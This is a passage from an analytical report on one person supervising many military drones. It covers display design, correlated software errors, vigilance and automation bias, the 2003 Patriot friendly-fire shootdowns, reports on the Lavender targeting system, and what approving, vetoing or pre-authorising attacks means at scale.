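FleetScape, the headset display that Xu and colleagues tested with drone pilots, also uses a sand table. It shows the selected drone in detail, reduces others to simple markers and hides those outside the area in view. The pilots who helped design it found the sand table insufficient on its own, so Xu and colleagues added a flat map and a text list of every drone's status. A pilot could fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continued automatically and could hold position or return home if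 they had a problem. With more than ten drones, pilots increasingly waited for problems and then reacted.

Another approach puts a layer of software between the person and the machines. Walker and colleagues describe research in which leader robots collect information from the robots around them and send the operator a summary. In the Pentagon's "Swarm Forge" experiment in January 2026, one leader drone directed three attack drones against three simulated tanks. Breaking Defense reports that the narrator of a video about the experiment said the leader would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a human operator had designated the targets. Even with four drones, it can be hard for an outsider to establish which decisions a person made.

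*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more layers, which has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Planning software works on long-term goals, a middle layer turns plans into specific decisions, and a lower layer carries them out and monitors the results. A separate rules program checks every consequential action against fixed limits and can block it. The person sets the goals and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that built GURU, and say their strongest evidence comes from aerodynamic simulation and space operations, not from controlling teams of aircraft.

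Each added layer reduces the number of messages that reach the commander, but it can also filter out important ones. If each layer passed on 90% of the problems a commander would want to hear about, a commander with two layers would hear about only 81% of them.

### What a summary hides

Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault. This need arose in the OFFSET exercises, where the dispatcher did not detect faults in some vehicles and kept assigning tasks to them. Commanders worked out from past performance which vehicles were unreliable and chose working ones by hand. The display also counted some vehicles as idle when hidden faults prevented them from accepting tasks.

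Orders could also fail without warning. A message might get lost, or a vehicle might be stuck on the terrain or still finishing a higher-priority task. In response, the designers put back some of the detail they had left out. They added warning icons above individual vehicles and let commanders see a vehicle's task queue by pointing at it.

A commander who looks closely at one vehicle sees less of the others. Xu and colleagues saw this problem in an early version of FleetScape, which automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots reached the drone faster but complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the final version zooms more gently.

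What a display leaves out also affects which mistakes a person can catch. OFFSET's map showed symbols for enemies and hazards at any distance, but showed symbols for civilians only when the commander moved in very close. This was a reasonable way to reduce clutter in an exercise with printed tags, but in a real operation, a commander looking at the whole town would see all the reported threats without seeing any reported civilians.

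Sending labels instead of pictures creates a similar problem. If a drone's software labels a doorway as a hazard, the commander sees a hazard symbol but no picture to check it against. The commander could request the picture, but sending it would take bandwidth and the time that the label was supposed to save.

Someone other than the operator can also look for faults. The other OFFSET team, described by Taranta and colleagues, had a "swarm health engineer" and a commander at separate screens alongside the swarm operator. The commander used the display only to follow events. This division of work could free someone to investigate individual faults, but it takes three people, which weakens the claim that one person can run the swarm.

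### One mistake, many machines

Drones that run the same software can all make the same mistake. In an invented example, five drones look at a bus, each has a 2% chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle, and the group reports an armoured vehicle if at least three agree. If their errors are independent, the group will misidentify about one bus in 13,000. If all five always err together, it will misidentify one in 50. Real drones would probably fall somewhere in between, because they see the bus from different angles. A commander who knows only that all five agreed cannot tell how reliable the identification is.

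A mistake on a shared map can mislead people about many machines at once. OFFSET's map drew a fixed-size ring around each simulated hazard to show the distance at which it could disable a vehicle. But obstacles and radio reflections changed that distance unpredictably, and hazards sometimes disabled vehicles that appeared safe. A ring that was too small would have understated the danger to every vehicle nearby.

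Grosvenor and colleagues cite the nuclear industry, where the main concern about simultaneous failures in digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. A drone force could run two independently developed recognition programs and alert the operator when they disagreed. It would have to pay for, test and update both, and programs trained on similar pictures might still make the same mistake.

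A separate program that enforces fixed limits can also help, because it does not depend on the drone's own decisions. But all the drones share those limits, so if someone enters a border one kilometre too far east, the program will allow every drone to cross the real one.

Trying an order on a few machines first puts fewer of them at risk. Adams and colleagues report that on 17 November 2021 the Fort Campbell team faced stronger winds than it had ever flown in, and planned to test one drone of each of two models before launching others. A test like this reveals faults that appear immediately, but it is less useful when conditions change, and drones still fell out of the sky later in that shift.

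### Knowing the goal but not the reason

A commander who orders a survey of building 17 knows what the drones are supposed to achieve, but may not know why one of them stops halfway there. OFFSET's commanders often had to guess whether a vehicle had crashed, broken down or lost its connection, and each required a different response. Position errors made it harder to guess correctly.

Two commanders sharing the swarm had the opposite problem. Each could see the other's tactics but not their purpose, because an order to survey a building did not record what the commander hoped to learn. Walker and colleagues suggest that orders containing more information would let one commander take over another's work with less discussion. Goal-based command could help by recording the purpose. But it also leaves software to make more of the decisions about how to achieve that purpose, including how each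 drone moves, so individual actions may be harder to explain.

Donovan said of the Orchestrator that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A language model could generate an explanation in ordinary English, but it could be fluent without being true. Grosvenor and colleagues cite an argument by Thore Graepel, a member of the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, that an explanation should trace how a system actually reached its conclusion and not be a story composed afterwards. GURU keeps a record of its rule checks and decisions for people to review. This would help an investigator the next day more than a commander with ten seconds to act, who would need a summary and would have to trust whatever produced it.

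### When a group is easier to oversee

Supporters of group command reply that a group behaving predictably can be easier to follow than many separate machines. When twenty drones search a field in evenly spaced lines, the operator has one pattern to remember and can easily spot a drone that leaves its line. If each drone had a different task, the operator would have to remember all twenty. Walker and colleagues add that a commander who gives one order to a group has more time to look at the surroundings and watch how the task develops.

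Leaving a group alone can improve its performance. After a new order, the members of some swarms need time to settle into a new pattern, and another order given too soon makes them start again. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Fan-out assumes the opposite, that a machine's performance declines while the operator is away.

The argument is strongest when the machines are doing similar work, their communications are reliable and the display makes it obvious when one strays from the group. OFFSET's opening surveys, in which groups of drones scanned buildings according to a plan, came close to these conditions. The argument is much weaker once machines start to fail or take on separate tasks, as they did later in the shifts.

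Predictable behaviour also does little to reveal a mistake that all the machines share. If all twenty drones search the wrong field in perfect lines, none of them stands out. The commander has to compare what the group is doing with the order or the map, and an error in the map will mislead the commander too. A commander who waits for a group to settle may also miss a mistake, because in the first minute a group that is still settling may look much like one that is carrying out its order wrongly.

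Walker and colleagues designed their system's group commands first, expecting reliable automation, and later had to add ways to inspect and direct single vehicles. They now recommend starting with controls for single vehicles and adding group commands as the automation matures.

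## What happens to human attention while machines run themselves?

Group commands relieve an operator of steering, but somebody still has to notice when the machines go wrong. While the software works well, that job is mostly waiting, and people do it badly. They miss more as a watch goes on, overlook things they seldom see, accept the machine's answer without checking, and need time to catch up when they have to take over. The usual remedy is software that directs the operator to whichever machine needs help. This works only for problems the software can recognise, so the operator gets no alert when a machine makes a mistake with high confidence.

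### Watching for rare events

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on watchfulness. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one small step a second, and report an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half-hours. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for that long without mistakes.

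People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, cites an early experiment in which responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. Short watches are therefore a sensible precaution for drone operators, but they require more operators, who are already scarce.

*Beyond detection rate* warns that the share of targets people detect can mislead, because it also depends on how willing they are to report something doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of how well a person tells targets from harmless events:

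d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of harmless events reported)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an operator starts a shift by reporting 90% of real faults and 10% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of 2.56. Two hours later the figures are 75% and 3%, and d′ is still about 2.56. The operator can still tell faults from harmless events as well as before but wants stronger evidence before reporting one, so a sharper display would help little. If the operator had still reported 10% of harmless events, d′ would have dropped to 1.96, and a break or a better display would make more sense.

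People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they aren't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some of these misses were probably hasty keystrokes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), using simpler pictures, found that most misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. An operator who has just dismissed a warning about an armed drone may not be able to correct the mistake.

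This effect reduces the benefit of better automation. If an upgrade cuts a drone's mistakes from one in ten to one in a hundred, the operator has far fewer to catch but is likely to miss a larger share of them.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Complacency, a related failure, is monitoring the automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

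In a 1993 experiment, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software watched the engine gauges. When the software's reliability never changed, people caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability rose and fell, they caught about four-fifths. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. An operator with many drones always has competing tasks, so people who check one drone in a trial, with nothing else to do, will perform better than they would in service.

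Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained crews, but it suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make operators trust it more than no introduction would.

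### Taking over after a quiet spell

Operators who rarely do a task themselves can lose the skill, though some parts of it fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft reasonably well, even those who seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the skills a supervisor needs most: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

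Training that leaves things out can have the same effect. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing about officers on Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Their training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

Even a skilled person needs time to take over from an automated system. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 38 metres in the shorter time and 514 in the longer. A designer who allows only for the average takeover time will leave slower drivers too little. Drivers who have taken the wheel may also still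 not understand what is happening on the road.

Control can also pass abruptly from the person to the machine. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes a fictional pilot who switches on a drone's autonomous attack mode when it is several hundred metres from an enemy vehicle, shortly before the video cuts out. The pilot can no longer stop the attack, and doesn't know whether the drone is still heading for the target or why the link failed. The agency expects the pilot's workload to rise even though the drone is now flying itself, because the pilot has to work out what is happening from other people's reports. It also warns that operators may not know which mode a drone is in, or whether one that loses its target will look for another.

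### Too much work and too little

An operator can miss a failing machine either because they are overloaded and have no time to look at it, or because they are underloaded and not paying attention. The remedies are nearly opposite, since taking work away helps an overloaded operator but may make matters worse for an underloaded one.

Idleness can hurt performance more than a heavy workload does. In Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out experiment, the longest delays came from operators who had nothing else to do. Hunt and colleagues cite research in which people controlling drones performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

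A force might try to relieve boredom by giving an idle operator more drones. If the extra drones need no intervention, the operator has more to watch but still nothing to do. When jamming or bad weather disrupts several drones at once, the operator goes from too little work to too much within seconds. A busy 30-minute trial will not show how operators handle this after five hours of inactivity.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

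Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Hawley (2017) describes the shootdowns in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

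#### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that as the aircraft began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them.

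The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the radio signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power. Some power failures did not set off a warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted identification code either, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

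Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry gives about one minute, while FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, with newly trained operators monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's human-factors work, says less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because investigators had the flight recorder and witness statements, though the times may be measured from different moments. The inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived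 Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew noticed the track and checked it, so this was not a failure of watchfulness in Mackworth's sense. But they had no source of information independent of the computer and no reason to doubt what it showed them.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone readied it.

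On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre agreed. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

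Hawley gives a different account. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

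The accounts disagree about what the radar detected and whether anyone meant to fire. The inquiry, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said that the staff had to launch quickly, but also that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which may or may not have been an order to fire. In Central Command's version, two similar systems made the same mistake, and people took their agreement as confirmation. In Hawley's version, the safeguard added after the first accident changed the meaning of a routine order, and the person who gave the order was thinking of its old meaning.

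#### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

Two fatal errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so rare that a test programme could easily miss them. But only nine of the eleven engagements were against real missiles, so the two errors made up 18% of the total. The proportion of wrong attacks depends on how many friendly or harmless objects the machine encounters for each enemy one, as well as on how well it tells them apart. A drone that searches a town for one armoured vehicle among thousands of cars has the same problem.

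#### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the US Air Force no longer let Patriot batteries fire without its permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles during the invasion, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

The Army also asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. The team found that crews had learned routines by rote, that inexperienced people often held key positions, and that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers had assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases including the Patriot shootings, likewise looks beyond the operators to how armed forces buy and develop software.

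Training now includes situations like those of 2003, and crews learn to question the computer's classification. The Army also tried out a new coordination centre, intended to give the people who decide whether to fire more complete information. Yet Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors remained "all-too-frequent" during the 2006 test of the updated system. Ten years later, training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He still accepts automatic fire against a mass of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm any crew.

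The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports a more recent misidentification, in December 2024, when the American cruiser shot down the jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's team could not help restore it. As in the Patriot shootings, the people in charge understood little of what was happening, but the investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, so automation may not have played the same part.

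### Software that chooses where the operator looks

The simplest way to direct attention is an alert that sounds when a reading crosses a threshold. Porat and colleagues' trial showed that alerts work very well for faults that sensors can measure. But with a large fleet, many alerts may sound at once, and software then has to select which machine the operator should see first.

Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, taught software to make that choice by watching a person make it:

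1. The person steers one robot, and the software learns to imitate the steering well enough for robots to run by themselves, with mistakes.
2. The person supervises four robots and takes over whichever one seems to need it most. The software records each choice.
3. The software learns to give each robot a score, based on its current state, that best explains the person's choices.
4. The person gets twelve robots, and the software keeps switching control to the one with the highest score.

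The model assumes that the chance of a person choosing robot *i* is e^(score of *i*) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the robots. If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. A robot's chance depends on how its score compares with the others at that moment. A robot that the person passes over may still need help, just less urgently than another one.

With that assumption, the software picked the robot the operator truly preferred 79% of the time in a simulation with an artificial operator. A simpler version, which treated every robot passed over as not needing help, did so 32% of the time. Twelve people then guided robots through a video game full of hazards, and did significantly better when the software chose which robot to guide. They also felt more successful, rating themselves 3.92 out of 7 compared with 2.25 without help. After they saw their scores, the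 ratings were 3.25 and 2.92, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a pilot study, Swamy and colleagues left all the robots on the screen and only highlighted the recommended one. People found this confusing and preferred automatic switching, but that took away their chance to notice something the software had not picked out.

At best, the software reproduces the operator's judgement, including its flaws. If the operator never checks robots that seem to be doing well, the software learns not to show them. It also scores each robot separately, so it may miss problems between machines, such as two drones on course to collide.

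Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, point out that one person can find even four robots hard to monitor, which casts doubt on the choices that such software learns from. They rank robots by need instead. Their main method normally puts stuck robots first, then those unsure what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. Whoever is free helps the top-ranked robot and stays with it for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching. In tests with 100 simulated robots, the method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives.

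That measure suits a warehouse better than an armed force. It divides the work the robots do by the time people spend helping them, so it rises when a robot works unobserved and falls when someone checks a robot that turns out to be fine. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even when somebody is free.

### Errors that raise no alarm

All these methods depend on the machine showing some sign of trouble. One way Hoque and colleagues measure uncertainty is to train several neural networks on different samples of the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. If none of the samples contains a decoy tank, all the networks may classify a decoy as a tank with high confidence, so the drone's priority would stay low.

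Suppose a group of drones labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 50 wrong. The software sends the 200 labels with the lowest confidence to the operator, and these include 40 of the mistakes. The software seems to the operator to be good at flagging its likely mistakes, but the other ten are among the 800 labels that nobody checks.

Checking all 800 labels at ten seconds each would take more than two hours. Ten of them, or one in 80, would be wrong. That is about as rare as the tools in the hardest of Wolfe's searches, where people missed 30%, and at that rate operators would miss three of the ten errors. Checking a random tenth of the labels would take about 13 minutes and find at most one error on average. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often the software is wrong, but it is unlikely to stop a particular mistaken attack. Planted errors could show whether operators are checking at all.

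The Tornado's identification equipment failed in this way, because its warning did not cover the fault that occurred. The RAF proposed a warning for every kind of failure, and also a check after take-off in which a controller would signal each aircraft and confirm that it replied. The check is the stronger measure, because a missing reply would reveal the fault even if the aircraft's own electronics did not detect it. A drone commander could similarly compare a drone's report with data from another kind of sensor, but this takes time, so it is practical only for the most important decisions.

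### Workload sensors and adaptive task-sharing

Some researchers want to monitor the operator as well as the machines. Hunt and colleagues describe how researchers have turned to brain activity, heart rate and pupil size because workload questionnaires come too late to help during a mission. Software could use these signals to hold back minor alerts or take over some tasks when the operator is overloaded, then return them when things are quiet.

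The signals are still unreliable outside the laboratory, as the equipment faults at Fort Campbell showed. Even a perfect sensor would measure effort rather than understanding. An operator absorbed in the wrong drone could show a healthy, moderate workload. A low reading could mean that the operator has everything under control or has stopped paying attention.

Moving tasks back and forth between the operator and the software creates further risks. Each time the software returns a task, the operator has to catch up, just as when the number of drones suddenly jumps. The operator also has to remember who is doing what, and in Hawley's account, the F/A-18 incident resulted from a failure to do this. Relieving an overloaded crew doesn't always help either. A sensor monitoring the Patriot crew facing the Tornado might well have shown overload, but handing the decision to the computer would have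 meant relying on its incorrect classification of the aircraft.

Workload sensors are safer when they are used to slow the machines down. If an operator is overloaded, surveillance drones can circle and armed drones can delay their attacks, without giving the software any new authority. A battery under missile attack cannot wait, so its commanders have to decide beforehand how much the crew can handle. A unit could also use sensor records from many shifts to check whether operators with twelve drones are regularly overloaded or idle, and change the number before the next mission.

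## What does approving an attack mean when one person covers many weapons?

To approve an attack, a person has to judge that a particular use of force is lawful and worth the harm it may do. The person can make that judgement when a weapon has found a target (in the loop), during a short countdown before it fires (on the loop), or before launch, when people set the limits within which it may attack (out of the loop). As one person covers more weapons, approving each strike leaves less time per decision, a countdown lets more attacks go ahead unexamined, and advance permission makes more attacks depend on a single forecast. No major rule limits how many weapons one person may cover.

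American policy makes similar distinctions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. It is also "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Other governments do not necessarily use these terms. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international talks have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse the American categories too, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

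### Approving each strike

An operator who approves each strike needs to know whether the object is a military target and who and what is near it, including any friendly troops. The operator decides after the machine has found the target, usually seconds or minutes before the strike, so the information is as current as possible.

At present, deciding whether to attack is often one person's only job. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS analysis, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. With one-to-many control, a single operator may do most of this work for a group of drones.

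Suppose one operator covers 12 drones, and each finds 10 possible targets an hour. The operator then has 120 decisions to make an hour, which allows 30 seconds for each if the operator does nothing else. If radio calls, alerts and moving the drones take up half the hour, 15 seconds remain for each decision.

A careful check might take longer than that, for example 15 seconds to study the picture, 15 to compare the location with a map of hospitals and other protected sites, 15 to estimate who is nearby, and 10 to confirm that no friendly troops are in the area. At 55 seconds per check, six drones would fill 55 minutes of every hour. Targets turn up in bunches, like the requests in the queue described earlier, so the operator could manage fewer than six.

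An operator with 12 drones who cannot keep up can let possible targets wait, reject some without looking, or check each one less carefully. The force will miss some targets if the operator does either of the first two, and a commander who counts strikes will soon notice. Less careful checking keeps the number of strikes up, so the commander may see nothing wrong. If the drones report 120 possible targets an hour and 5% are mistakes, an operator who catches four of the six mistakes still approves two attacks on the wrong target every hour.

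Software can save time by sorting information for the operator, but this can also take the decision away from them. In paragraph 4.19 of its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence warns against AI filtering information so that "only one rational decision is available to the operator", which creates the "illusion" of a human decision. For example, a screen might show a vehicle in a red box with the labels "armoured vehicle, 94%" and "no civilians detected". An operator with only that information would approve the strike. The screen doesn't show that the camera covered only one side of the street or that the map was a month old, and knowing either fact might change the operator's decision.

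Giving this operator five minutes instead of 30 seconds would change little, because there is nothing more to examine. For the extra time to help, the display would have to include the picture itself, the evidence against the classification and a note of what the software had not checked. Examining all of that takes time, so the operator could cover fewer drones.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

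The best-known account of rapid approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

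The sources also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army had reached that figure by manually checking a sample of several hundred people, and then approved wide use of the system. If the same rate applied to the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

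These accounts conflict on what officers did with the software's output, and the evidence for the 20-second figure is anonymous testimony. But the sources agree on the main points, and a rule requiring independent checks does not show how long people spent on them.

One officer told reporters of handling dozens of targets a day in this way. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so a shortage of time in the working day cannot explain such short checks. According to the sources, officers were told to treat Lavender's classification much like an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. If so, halving the number of targets per officer would not have improved their decisions. An armed force that limits the number of drones per operator would also have to specify what each approval must include.

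Lavender worked from intelligence records about people, not from drone cameras, but similar targeting software is becoming a permanent part of other militaries. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, a formal long-term programme. CSIS does not report how long users spend on each target.

### A time-limited veto

Under a time-limited veto, the weapon reports a target and attacks after a set delay unless the operator stops it. The operator needs the same information as someone approving a strike, and must also track which countdowns are running. Because the designer of the countdown sets when the operator must decide, the operator may have to do so before being ready.

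This arrangement makes most sense for missile defence, where an operator may have no time to approve an attack. The US directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people. But Patriot's automatic mode also allowed a veto, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

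A veto is riskier than approval when the operator falls behind, because inaction lets the attack go ahead. Suppose the 12 drones each report 10 possible targets an hour at random times, and attack after 30 seconds unless the operator vetoes. A proper check takes all 30 seconds, so the operator cannot check a target that appears during another check. On these assumptions, the drones attack half of these targets without a full check.

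| Drones | Possible targets an hour | Average time available for each | Attacks proposed that no one fully checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 2 minutes | 20% |
| 6 | 60 | 1 minute | 33% |
| 12 | 120 | 30 seconds | 50% |
| 24 | 240 | 15 seconds | 67% |

Even with three drones, when the operator has an average of two minutes per target, one in five proposed attacks gets no full check because some appear close together in time. A longer countdown would help, but a target such as a moving vehicle may be gone before it ends. The operator could also stop every attack they had no time to check. This would be safer and would amount to approving each strike, except that the operator would have to press a button to prevent an attack instead of to start one.

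### When jamming removes the veto

For a veto to work, the drone's report of what it is about to attack has to reach the operator by radio, and the operator's order to stop has to reach the drone. If jamming, terrain or distance blocks either message until the countdown ends, the attack goes ahead. The weapon is then acting on permission that someone gave before launch, however its designers describe it.

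It may also be acting without the safeguards that planned advance permission would have included. People who expect to have a veto may set a wide area and a loose description of the target because they plan to stop any bad choices. A jammer that covers the whole valley would remove the veto over all 12 drones at once and leave only those loose limits.

Designers can prevent a drone from firing after its link is jammed by making it hold fire unless it keeps receiving a signal from the operator's station. But the enemy could then disarm the whole group by jamming that signal. The signal also shows only that the link works, and an operator with 12 drones to watch may be looking at a different one when a drone fires.

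Armed forces have a strong reason to let drones continue alone when they lose contact with their operators. CSIS calls the link to an operator the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without it. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that a more automated machine needs less radio bandwidth and withstands interference better. These are good reasons to let a drone navigate by itself, but whether to let it attack by itself is a separate decision. A drone that loses its link could fly home, circle until the link returns, or continue only against a target that the operator had already approved.

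The 2012 version of the US directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and attack new targets by themselves. The 2023 version dropped this explicit requirement, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still rules out such attacks. It also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. It does not make a working communications link a condition for attack by weapons approved as autonomous.

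### Permission in advance

Anyone who approves an attack in advance needs to know who and what will be in the area for as long as the weapon may attack there, and which harmless objects its sensors might mistake for targets. The operator may be able to follow events later, but the weapon does not need the operator to do so.

The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend, or else break off or get further instructions. It also distinguishes between a known group of targets and a general type. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a particular formation of enemy tanks that an operator has picked out. If it has permission to attack every tank of a certain model in the valley, it is autonomous, because it will select targets that no person has seen.

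Approving or vetoing attacks gets harder for the operator as the number of weapons grows, but giving permission in advance takes no more time for 200 drones than for two. This makes advance permission suitable for large numbers, but it also means that nothing in the procedure slows a force down when the forecast behind the permission is wrong. Suppose planners believe all civilians have left a valley, and the drones' software mistakes 2% of lorries for armoured vehicles. If 500 lorries full of refugees drive through, the software will misidentify about ten. Two single-use attack drones could hit at most two of those lorries, while twelve could hit all ten.

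Limits on area, duration and target type would not prevent this, because every attack would comply with them. A limit on the number of attacks would help. A force could let the first drone attack and make the others wait until someone had examined the result, though this again requires a person's time and a working link.

#### The case for it

Supporters can point out that armed forces have always authorised force in advance. Gunners fire at places they cannot see, and nobody can recall the shell. A "fire and forget" missile finds its own way to the target after launch. The US directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only their chosen target will be in the missile's view when its seeker switches on. Mines wait for a target with no one watching, and the directive does not cover them.

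Deciding in advance can also be more careful. Planners have hours to consult maps, intelligence and lawyers, while the operator in the example has 30 seconds. Being present does not guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger recalls a platoon that was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Ramos still uses the experience to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons.

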